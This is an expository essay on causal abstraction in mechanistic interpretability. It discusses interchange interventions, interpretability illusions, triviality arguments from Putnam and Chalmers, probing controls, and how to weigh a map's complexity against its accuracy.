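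After a swap of q, the network gives the source's answer. The algorithm combines the source's q with the base's "p or r". If the source's q is False, both results are False. If it is True, they agree when "p or r" has the same value in source and base. The probability of that is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The swap is therefore right with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 13/16, or about 81%.

Swapping "p or r" does nothing under this map, and the same calculation gives 81% for it. An algorithm can therefore score 81% in a layer that contains neither of its variables. The exact figure depends on the mix of inputs, which may differ from the experiment's, but a score of 75% or 80% on a task like this should not count as partial confirmation.

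More flexible maps hardly distinguished the two algorithms, but two trained networks are too few to estimate an error rate. It is also somewhat unclear what "wrong" means here, because building one algorithm into a network ensures that certain interventions work but doesn't prevent a second set from working too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which Sutter and colleagues cite on this point, shows that many algorithms can match the same network.

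Methods can also be tested on networks with planted circuits, such as those in InterpBench, which Gupta and co-authors published in 2024. A circuit is the set of components and connections that a network uses for a task. Mueller and colleagues followed this approach and trained a model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, then measured how well various methods ranked its connections. A score of 1 means that every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it, and random guessing gives about one half. The best method scored 0.81. The most direct one, which swaps each connection in turn and measures the effect, scored only 0.28, perhaps because it needs so much computation that they had to use fewer examples.

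These figures concern connections rather than variables, so a method could find every component that matters and still assign the wrong meaning to what those components compute. The two networks with And-Or and And-Or-And are more relevant evidence of how often DAS accepts a variable that isn't there.

### A swap that works through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that even a linear search can succeed without finding anything the network uses. Their simplest example has one input x and three hidden units:

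h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
output = 2 h2 + h3.

The output equals x. The unit h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h2 could affect the output but is always zero. Only h3 carries x to the output. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5.

| What the researcher swaps | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
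| h1 and h2, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the sum h1 + h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap rotates h1 and h2 into their sum and their difference. It sets the sum to the source's value, 5, and leaves the difference at the base's value, 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2. The output is then 5. The swap gives the right answer for every base and source, so the direction would have a perfect IIA. But replacing both units completely has no effect. The swap takes information from h1, which doesn't affect the output, and uses it to activate h2, which is normally zero.

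Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and looked for it in GPT-2 Small. They chose an MLP layer, which processes each token's state separately. The layer expands the state to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later layers. Wang and colleagues had already found that this layer contributes little to indirect object identification.

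They trained DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names. They measured its effect on the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, which is about 3.5 on average, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. If the difference falls by more than 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction of the difference | Answers flipped |
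|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state that later layers read | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping only the direction in the MLP layer nearly halves the model's preference, but swapping the entire layer slightly strengthens it. Removing the part of the direction that later layers do not use eliminates most of the effect. That part has no effect by itself, so most of the effect depends on the two parts together, as in the small example.

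This direction flips only 4.2% of the answers, so it would have failed by the measure used in most of the experiments above. Makelov and colleagues prefer the difference in scores because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three such effects together would change the answer. The result therefore shows that DAS can find a spurious direction with a real influence, but not that such a direction reaches an IIA near 100% in a trained language model.

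They found the same mechanism in factual recall. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the network's weights, so an edit can also work through a normally inactive path. This would explain why Hase and co-authors could earlier edit a fact successfully in layers where it did not seem to be stored.

### Whether the example is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The team of seven includes all five people who wrote the 2023 DAS paper. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

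The small network shows how hard it is to tell which interventions belong to the network. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues checked a direction by removing the part of it that later layers ignore. In the small network, the output ignores any change that leaves 2h2 + h3 the same. Removing the ignored part from the direction of the sum h1 + h2 leaves the direction (0, 2, 1). Swapping along it moves the state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is again 5. The check therefore fails to flag the example used to introduce the illusion.

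The reason is that the example labels h1 as ignored and h2 as silent, while the check divides the space differently. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are artificial in the small network, where a rotation can swap the roles of h3 and the supposedly spurious direction. They argue that a real transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the state that bypasses it, and these are separate parts of the network.

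That answer gives some descriptions of a state priority over others, for example those that follow the network's components. Abstraction under translation leaves this priority out. If every one-to-one re-description of a state is equally acceptable, we have no reason to prefer h3 to the sum of h1 and h2, or to call either one spurious. The circuit M* raised the same issue, since e2 existed there only in the researcher's translation.

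Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state also gives an incomplete answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that in GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The direction they reject also has a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. An unusually large effect is therefore not enough to identify an illusion, which Makelov and colleagues define by its mechanism rather than by the size of its effect.

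The training objective can produce such excesses without any unusual mechanism. In the small network, a swap along a direction u, scaled to length one, changes the output by

(5 − 1) × (w · u) × (v · u),

where w = (1, 0, 1) shows how the state depends on x and v = (0, 2, 1) shows how the output depends on the state. The direction halfway between w and v makes this product largest, at about 8.3. The output then rises from 1 to 9.3, even though swapping the whole state gives only 5. A search that rewards the largest possible effect finds this direction. A search for an output of exactly 5 does not, but it still has many directions to choose from, including h3 and the sum of h1 and h2.

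For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues trained their directions to push the difference in scores as far as possible, so some excess is expected. But that can't explain the whole result in the MLP layer, because swapping the entire layer moved the model slightly the wrong way, and exaggerating that effect would not reverse it. The better explanation there is still the combination of an ignored part and a normally silent one.

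### States that no input produces

In the small network, every ordinary state has the form (x, 0, x). Swapping the sum of h1 and h2 produces (3, 2, 1), and swapping h3 produces (1, 0, 5), so a rule that rejects any swap producing a state outside this form would reject both. In the h3 swap, however, the only mismatch is that the first unit keeps the base's value while the third takes the source's, which does no harm because h1 has no effect on the output.

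*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes two ways that an intervention can move a state away from ordinary ones. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it may instead activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs, so that the output reflects behaviour the network normally never shows. A researcher can't tell these cases apart by measuring only the distance from ordinary states.

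Makelov and colleagues found the second kind in GPT-2. They measured how much the MLP layer contributes to the direction that later attention heads use to choose between the names. After the swap, this contribution differed strongly between the two name orders, with the opposite sign from before, so the layer was affecting the later heads in a way it doesn't on ordinary sentences.

The proof of the existence theorem uses this freedom in the most extreme way, by constructing artificial states, and a search with a flexible map can also find interventions that rely on such states. Neither the theorem's conditions nor IIA penalizes this, because both depend only on the effect of a swap, not on whether the network could reach the resulting state by itself.

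*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that can help avoid such states by choosing directions that divide a state into parts which depend on each other as little as possible. If two parts are nearly independent, any combination of their values is likely to resemble an ordinary state. In the small network, the sum h1 + h2 and the remaining coordinates both reveal x, so they are completely dependent and the method would not separate them. This protects against the illusion, but the method would not separate h3 from h1 either, and it might fail to separate real variables that are correlated in the data, such as a city's country and its language.

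Another option is to fit the map without rewarding swaps for producing the predicted output, as DAS does. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a state as a combination of parts, each standing for one symbol in one position. The researchers fit a model to this description to obtain the parts, then replace one of them to change a single letter. These edits achieved nearly perfect accuracy in small networks that manipulate sequences of letters, across several architectures and tasks. It is much harder to attribute that accuracy to the search, since the swaps had no part in choosing the map.

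## Whether a proof of existence shows that the network runs the algorithm

When a search fails, as it did for the identity of the first argument, the existence theorem still gives reason to think that suitable interventions exist. Someone could therefore skip the search and argue from the theorem alone that the network runs the algorithm, or, in the usual philosophical term, implements it:

1. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction under translation of the system.
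2. By the theorem, every algorithm that computes the network's function and fits into its layers is an abstraction under translation of the network.
3. The network therefore implements all of these algorithms.

This argument implies that the trained equality network simultaneously compares both pairs, compares only the left pair in a separate step, and copies the first object.

The first premise is stronger than the principle "No Computation without Abstraction", which makes abstraction under translation necessary for implementation but not sufficient. Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a definition that makes it sufficient as well, "relative to a suitable class" of translations. Because the theorem allows every one-to-one translation, the argument works only if the suitable class includes all translations, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

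### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers of mind had already faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor. Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that these claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organization. If so, running the right computation can't be what gives a human a mind.

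Putnam's method amounts to labelling a system's states after the fact. Suppose an automaton cycles through green, amber and red, and a rock warms in the sun for six minutes, passing through a different physical state each minute. We label the rock's states in minutes 1 and 4 "green", 2 and 5 "amber", and 3 and 6 "red". The rock then goes through green, amber, red, green, amber, red, just as the automaton does.

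Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation also requires the system to follow the automaton's rules in situations that did not occur. If a cloud had covered the sun after minute 3, the rock would have cooled from "red" back to "amber", whereas the automaton always goes from red to green. Chalmers also divided the automaton's state into components. The system needs a part for each component, and the parts have to affect one another as the rules require. An automaton with three two-valued components has eight possible states, and the system has to behave correctly from all eight, including those that a particular run never visits.

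Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes that unrealized alternatives matter. It sets aside Putnam's claim about every automaton and defends a weaker claim about only the states that an automaton goes through on a fixed input over a limited time. This may be enough for an argument about whether a brain's psychological states are computational, but it helps little with neural networks, because researchers who ask whether a network runs an algorithm want to know what would happen if one of its variables had another value.

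### Why Chalmers's reply does not stop the theorem

The small XOR network shows how the theorem goes beyond Putnam's labelling. In the copying algorithm, v is a copy of the input a. Putnam's method would label the network's states v = 1 for the two inputs where a is 1 and v = 0 for the others. These labels would be right on every ordinary run, but they wouldn't specify which activations mean "v is 1 and everything else is as on the input (0, 0)". The theorem's map assigns this combination to the activations (4, 0), from which the network outputs 1, as the algorithm requires.

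The map assigns a state to every such combination, so it covers what would happen under each permitted intervention. It also gives v its own coordinate, which a researcher can change without changing the other. The map therefore seems to meet both of Chalmers's demands. Geiger, Harding and Icard accordingly read the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, which plausibly affects their own causal account of implementation as well as all the earlier ones.

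A defender of Chalmers can object that the coordinate v isn't a part of the network, since it depends on both neurons. If every part has to be a set of neurons, the theorem no longer applies. But then the trained equality network doesn't implement the both-equalities algorithm either, because researchers found its variables only after rotating a layer. The defender needs a definition of "part" that allows rotations but excludes lookup tables, and requiring components doesn't provide one.

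The theorem is otherwise much weaker than Putnam's claim. It can't show that a wall runs a word processor, because it applies only to a network that already gives the right answers, has enough room for the algorithm and keeps different inputs distinct. The inputs and outputs also keep their usual meaning. Only the choice among algorithms that compute the same function is trivial.

### Requiring an assumption about how networks store information

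Sutter and colleagues respond that causal abstraction is vacuous unless researchers assume something about how a network encodes information. This is reasonable, because researchers use the method to find out which algorithm a network runs, and a test that every candidate passes can't favour any of them. Earlier studies avoided the problem because their methods contained such assumptions. Researchers who search through sets of neurons assume that each variable has its own neurons, and those who search through rotations assume that variables lie along directions in activation space. Under either assumption, an algorithm can fail the test, so passing is some evidence that the network runs it.

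The assumption of linear encoding is hard to justify, because a method that presupposes it can't show that it's true. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing families of maps instead. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The researchers are inclined to conclude that the encoding is linear, but acknowledge that they can't formalize this intuition.

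Researchers who used probes, small models that read information from activations, faced the same problem. A complex probe can learn the task on its own, and a simple one can miss information that is there. They tried controlling for how much a probe can memorize, weighing its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how short a description it allows. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled the debate.

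Calling the unrestricted notion "vacuous" is also a little too strong. Even with unlimited maps, it rules out algorithms that compute the wrong function or need more successive steps than the network has layers. But it can't distinguish between the algorithms that remain, and researchers usually want to know which of those the network runs.

### Accepting the conclusion as a minimal notion

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the conclusion, for the interventionist reason already given for M*. With a suitable translation, someone can change each of the algorithm's variables separately and predict the result. They find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer someone interested in one network, one fixed task and one moment in time.

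But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. People rarely care about only one fixed set of inputs, and a good explanation depends on what someone wants to know, such as how the system will handle new cases. They therefore take the common feeling that the circuit M* doesn't really run the both-equalities algorithm to be about what makes a good explanation, which gives no reason to change the definition of implementation. The definition can stay simple, without a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable translations.

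This position is harder to maintain when it is applied to what a network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that an internal state gets its meaning largely from its causal role, as described by the algorithm. If a network implements every algorithm that fits, it has a state that plays the role of each variable in each of those algorithms. The equality network would then represent whether x1 equals x2, which object x1 is, and anything else that some algorithm for the task stores. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that loose limits on the translation may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

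Mistakes also become hard to describe. Suppose a network treats two slightly different objects, A and A′, as equal. On the input (A, A′, B, C) neither pair matches, so the right answer is True, but the network answers False. An algorithm whose first step stores "x1 equals x2, or they are A and A′" reproduces the network's answers exactly, including the mistake, so the theorem applies to it and not to the intended algorithm. By this algorithm's standard, the network has represented everything correctly, even though it's natural to say that it wrongly represents the first pair as equal.

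Geiger, Harding and Icard recognize this problem. To say that a network misrepresents something, we sometimes have to prefer a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one, perhaps because the less accurate one is simpler, or because a larger system treats the network's answer as an error and corrects it. Their definition of implementation is still consistent, but it provides no basis for that preference. The dispute about which algorithm the network "really" runs therefore becomes a dispute about which implemented algorithm explains its behaviour.

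### Restricting the maps by naturalness or by meaning

Others would reject the argument's conclusion by allowing fewer translations. One proposal, which Geiger, Harding and Icard connect with Peter Godfrey-Smith, requires translations to be natural. The map for the XOR network shows why this is appealing. It assigns the coordinates (4, 0) to the activations (1, 1) only because the coordinates (1, 1) are already assigned to another state, and nothing about the network makes this choice better than countless others. Most researchers would accept a standard that excluded this assignment but allowed rotations.

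It is less clear what such a standard would measure. Every translation can be reversed, so if we started from the new coordinates, the neurons would look like the contrived description. We can choose between the two descriptions by looking at how the network computes. Its next layer takes weighted sums of the neurons, and these are still weighted sums after a rotation, whereas a lookup table replaces them with an enormous list of cases. But this only ranks translations on a scale, with small reversible networks somewhere in the middle, and there is no obvious place to set a cutoff. A strict cutoff would also exclude codes that some networks do use, such as the onion representation.

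Preferring a natural map to the lookup table also conflicts with interventionism in a more basic way. The lookup table gives the same control over its list of inputs as a natural map would, so the preference must rest on something besides control.

Another group, including Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla, relies on an independent account of what the system's states represent. A simple device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low, middle or high, shows why this might help. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count only "high" as 1, the device computes AND. If we count both "middle" and "high" as 1, it computes OR. The two descriptions use the same variables and differ only in how they group the values. Shagrir is concerned with such cases, in which one system implements several automata at once. The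 causal structure doesn't determine which description is better, but the device's surroundings might. For example, if the output drives a motor that starts only on "high", AND is the better description.

This doesn't carry over easily to the theorem. The theorem already fixes what the inputs and outputs mean, but the disputed variables lie between them, where nothing like the motor determines their meaning. We would need an account that assigns meaning to these internal states without first assuming an algorithm.

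The criteria that philosophers commonly use don't obviously provide this. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) lists three, following Harding. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. In the XOR network, the coordinate v equals a on every ordinary input, so it carries information about a. The theorem's map is constructed so that changing v changes the output as it would in the copying algorithm. We could even say that v misrepresents a when a researcher sets it to the wrong value.

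The map therefore passes unless we interpret "influence" more strictly, for instance as what the later layers do with v when nobody intervenes. Millière and Buckner add the condition that an intervention's effect should not be explainable as a mere perturbation away from the training data. This may count against artificial states such as (4, 0), which no input produces. But the condition concerns the states that an intervention creates, and a researcher could apply it without any theory of meaning.

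### Control that nobody can exercise

In the equality network, no one has yet produced a map for the identity of the first argument that works on new inputs. Whether the theorem still establishes how the network would respond to a change in that variable depends on what "can" means in "this variable can be changed".

James Woodward, the philosopher most associated with interventionism, requires only that an intervention be possible in principle. As Millière and Buckner summarize his view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. The statistician Paul Holland proposed the slogan "no causation without manipulation" in 1986, and Geiger, Harding and Icard take him to mean manipulation that people can carry out in practice.

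Woodward's standard is attractive because many good causal claims concern changes that nobody can make. For example, physicists can calculate how the tides would change if the Moon were twice as far away, because they know exactly what change they are considering and have a theory of gravity, tested on other bodies, that predicts the result.

The existence theorem doesn't put us in that position. Suppose we ask what the XOR network would output on (0, 0) if v were 1. The copying algorithm and the AND algorithm give opposite answers, and each is right under its own map. The question doesn't specify a state of the network until someone says which activations correspond to the change. Once someone says (4, 0), we can start the network from those activations and read off the output without consulting either algorithm. The theorem guarantees that, for each algorithm, some map makes its answers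 to what-if questions correct, but it doesn't specify which map.

Requiring manipulation in practice also has an odd consequence. Suppose someone uses a larger reversible network next year and finds the missing map for the identity of the first argument. Under this requirement, the equality network would then start to implement the algorithm even though its weights had not changed. Implementation is supposed to be a fact about the network, so possibility in principle seems the better standard. An explanation, however, has to be useful to someone, so it is reasonable to ask for a map that people can specify.

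Being able to carry out the manipulation isn't enough for a good explanation. Anyone can apply the XOR network's lookup table, but it explains very little because its author has to know every answer before writing it.

### What a particular map can tell us

Another objection is that we learn nothing about this network from a statement that is true of every competent one. Suppose two networks solve the equality task and we want to know which of them compares the pairs separately. If both meet the theorem's assumptions, a suitable translation must exist for each, so knowing that a translation exists doesn't help us decide between them.

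This reasoning is sound, but it concerns only the fact that a translation exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes another kind of explanation that exists for every network and every input. The "straightforward explanation" of a network's answer is the complete record of the computation that produced it, which is also a formal proof that the network gives that answer. Although such a record always exists, it describes its own network in full detail. The problem with these explanations is that they are neither concise nor illuminating.

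We might learn a great deal from a particular map even though some map always exists. The map in the theorem's proof contains facts about the network, but we could use the same facts to build a map for a rival algorithm, so they are not evidence for the algorithm we chose. A map from a narrow family, such as rotations, seems more promising, because many algorithms may have no good map in that family.

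Sutter, Yao and colleagues test this in *Parasite Features* with the false grammar rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. Suppose its state contains two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later uses it. The second determines the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above it, and equals −0.5 for both words because both are singular.

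| | First number | Second number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Swapping the sum makes the verb appear to depend on the subject's gender, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. The swap resembles the one in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, except that it uses a direction the model needs for ordinary grammar instead of activating a normally inactive unit.

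The researchers then looked for this effect in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They rotated its state, applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swapped one of those two. This family of maps is only slightly larger than the family of rotations, yet the search found a swap that strongly shifted the model's choice of verb according to the false rule. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

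They did the same for the carried digit in Llama 3.1, which rotations had failed to isolate. With the slightly larger family, they found a swap that worked well. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy would probably have reported finding the carry variable.

The map itself gave reasons for doubt. The researchers moved the state to points all over the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Moving along one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the other, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. By contrast, when they trained the same kind of map for real agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could also be the one that changed the verb. Llama also hardly needed the plane to add, although the swap could control the answer. When the researchers deleted the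 plane from the model's state, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they deleted random planes.

The diagnosis is more secure for grammar than for addition, because we know that a subject's gender doesn't determine whether an English verb is plural, whereas a carry does determine the tens digit. The case against the carry variable therefore rests on the right angle and the deletion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that language models can make up for deleted parts, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof. A particular map can be informative, but in both tasks the information came from further tests on the map, and a high accuracy score alone would have been misleading.

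### How many algorithms fit one small network

Many algorithms can fit the same network even when the maps are limited. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues used only sets of neurons and counted the explanations of networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers began with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their variables. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 different assignments of variables to neurons had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They then started from the network instead and looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates, which gives 45,543 interpretations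 in total.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

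Many of the explanations in these totals differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. In several of them, two neurons in the first layer represent "not both inputs are true" and "neither input is true". A neuron in the next layer can then be read as "at least one of these two statements is true" or as "the first statement is true". These readings differ only when the second statement is true and the first is false, which no input can produce. An intervention could separate them, but the count of circuit interpretations relies on ordinary runs, so it includes many readings that Chalmers's demand about unrealized alternatives might rule out.

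The count based on interventions is more selective. For the same network, the researchers listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and found that only four had a perfect assignment. All four use the same two facts, whether both inputs are true and whether at least one is, and map them to the same first-layer neurons. They differ mainly in where they place the word "not" and in whether they repeat a step. So when only neurons can serve as variables, this network implements few of the listed formulas. The theorem's unlimited maps would remove the distinction between these four and the rest, for every formula that fits into a network meeting the theorem's assumptions.

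Even so, a perfect score doesn't show where the network represents a variable. In that network, either of two neurons could represent "at least one input is true". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm isn't unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that, for exact transformations, agreement under interventions doesn't show where the low-level system represents each variable.

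Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with several explanations that all work. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions from different basic quantities. The comparison fits the four XOR formulas fairly well, since they are close to restatements of one another. It fits less well when one algorithm stores a copy of x1 and another only compares x1 with x2, because the two algorithms imply that the network keeps track of different things.

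### Inferring structure from behaviour

The theorem lets us draw conclusions about what we can find inside a network from what the network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare it with older results that allow a similar inference. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. For example, a heating controller that keeps a room at 20 degrees has to respond differently when the room loses heat faster, so its settings must correspond in some way to the state of the room. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well enough under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

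People usually welcome such results because they narrow down what a successful agent can be like, so it is fair to ask why the theorem of Sutter and colleagues should count as bad news. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that all these results leave the same gap. None of them restricts the map between the agent's states and the structure it is said to contain, or describes the form that structure takes inside the agent.

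Richens and Everitt's result rules out an agent that performs that well without having learned anything about causes in its environment, whereas the existence theorem rules out no algorithm that computes the network's function and fits into its layers. The theorem can be read as a claim about how flexible competent networks are, since in principle someone could control such a network through the variables of any of these algorithms. It gives no reason to think the network arrived at its answers by one of them rather than another.

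Richens and Everitt also make a much stronger assumption about behaviour, because their agent has to cope with many changes and not just one fixed task. Requiring a system to do more may leave fewer possible explanations of how it works. Méloux and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained networks of a fixed width to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly after that. With unlimited maps, extra tasks only rule out algorithms that get those tasks wrong, so every algorithm that gets all the tasks right and fits into the network still passes.

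## Limits on the map and prediction of new cases

If any map is allowed, adding tasks can't single out one algorithm, so researchers have to be stricter about the map or the evidence for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the map unrestricted in their minimal notion of implementation, but they accept that explanation requires this added strictness. They want a good explanation to cover untried inputs and the effects of further training.

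### What the next layer can read

Most researchers allow only linear maps, and the way networks compute partly supports this choice. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out in one step a variable that lies along a direction in the previous layer. Neuroscientists argue similarly that if a linear model can decode information from one brain area, another area could easily use that information.

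Suppose a unit holds h = a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and we are looking for the variable v = a XOR b. It is 1 when h is 1, and 0 when h is 0 or 2. No weighted sum can separate the middle value from the two outer ones. But the next layer can compute v with two units:

v = max(0, h) − 2 max(0, h − 1).

Once the network has computed these two units, v is a weighted sum of their activations. A linear search would therefore find v in the second layer, where the network finishes computing it, but not in the first. A non-linear map could recover v from the first layer, but only by performing the last step of the computation itself. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps for locating where a network computes something.

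This argument also partly answers the objection by Sutter and colleagues that linear methods assume the encoding they are meant to investigate. Anyone can check in the network's code that the next layer takes weighted sums, so that part of the argument assumes nothing about the encoding. However, the argument shows only that a linear encoding is convenient for the next layer. A network with dozens of layers could store a variable in a form that takes several steps to decode, and the small recurrent networks with the onion code do something like this.

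Work on the board game Othello shows that a failed linear search can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Li and co-authors trained a language model on lists of moves and reported in 2023 that it represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then found a linear code by testing whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A piece is black if it belongs to that player and it is Black's turn, or if neither is true. The colour therefore depends on a comparison of two facts, much like v above, and a linear probe can miss it even when the model represents both facts linearly.

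Geiger, Harding and Icard write that they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Most searches have used linear maps, which could miss such a variable, so the lack of known examples is limited evidence that none exist.

A restriction to linear maps can also be too loose. In the false grammar rule of *Parasite Features*, a linear map joined a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the answer. Sutter and colleagues report that the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of their linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even these maps may have supplied some of the ability. Some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others find them needlessly restrictive.

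Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when a researcher has independent reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### How researchers tried to settle this for probes

A more complex map usually scores higher, but it's also more likely to compute the variable itself rather than read it from the network. The same trade-off arose earlier with probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed that if a network's activations lose no information about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The existence theorem similarly relies on every layer keeping different inputs distinct.

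Hewitt and Liang addressed this by giving the probe a second, meaningless task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity, and measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

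| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one memorizes meaningless labels nearly as well. Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but their selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorize.

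Others doubted that the random labels measure what they should. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorization is the best strategy for such a task, which makes the task an odd comparison for one that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task also fell substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and subtracting it removes some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

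Two other proposals measured complexity directly. Pimentel and another group of co-authors suggested reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. The results form a Pareto curve, made up of the probes that no other probe beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both in bits. A description of the data consists of the probe plus corrections for its mistakes, and the best probe gives the shortest description. Voita and Titov present this method as an improvement on selectivity, which requires researchers to tune the probe's settings.

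### A simple map at 90% and a complex one at 100%

These proposals also apply fairly directly to interventions. A map for interventions has two constraints that a probe doesn't: it must be reversible, and the later layers must turn the states it produces into the right answers. Neither constraint limits how complicated the map can be, so the researcher still has to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

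Suppose two maps compete to explain a layer of 16 units. One is a rotation with an IIA of 90%. The other is a ten-layer reversible network with an IIA of 100%. The rotation has 120 adjustable angles, while the reversible network has about 5,600 adjustable numbers. We can subtract a penalty from each score for every thousand numbers:

| Penalty per 1,000 numbers | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|
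| None | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 point | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| 3 points | 89.6 | 83.2 |

The reversible network scores higher than the rotation with a penalty of 1 point and lower with a penalty of 3, and they tie at about 1.8. No fact about the network determines which penalty to use. A Pareto curve avoids the choice by including both maps, but it doesn't show which of them explains the layer. It can only rule out maps that are clearly worse, such as one with 5,600 numbers and a score of 89%.

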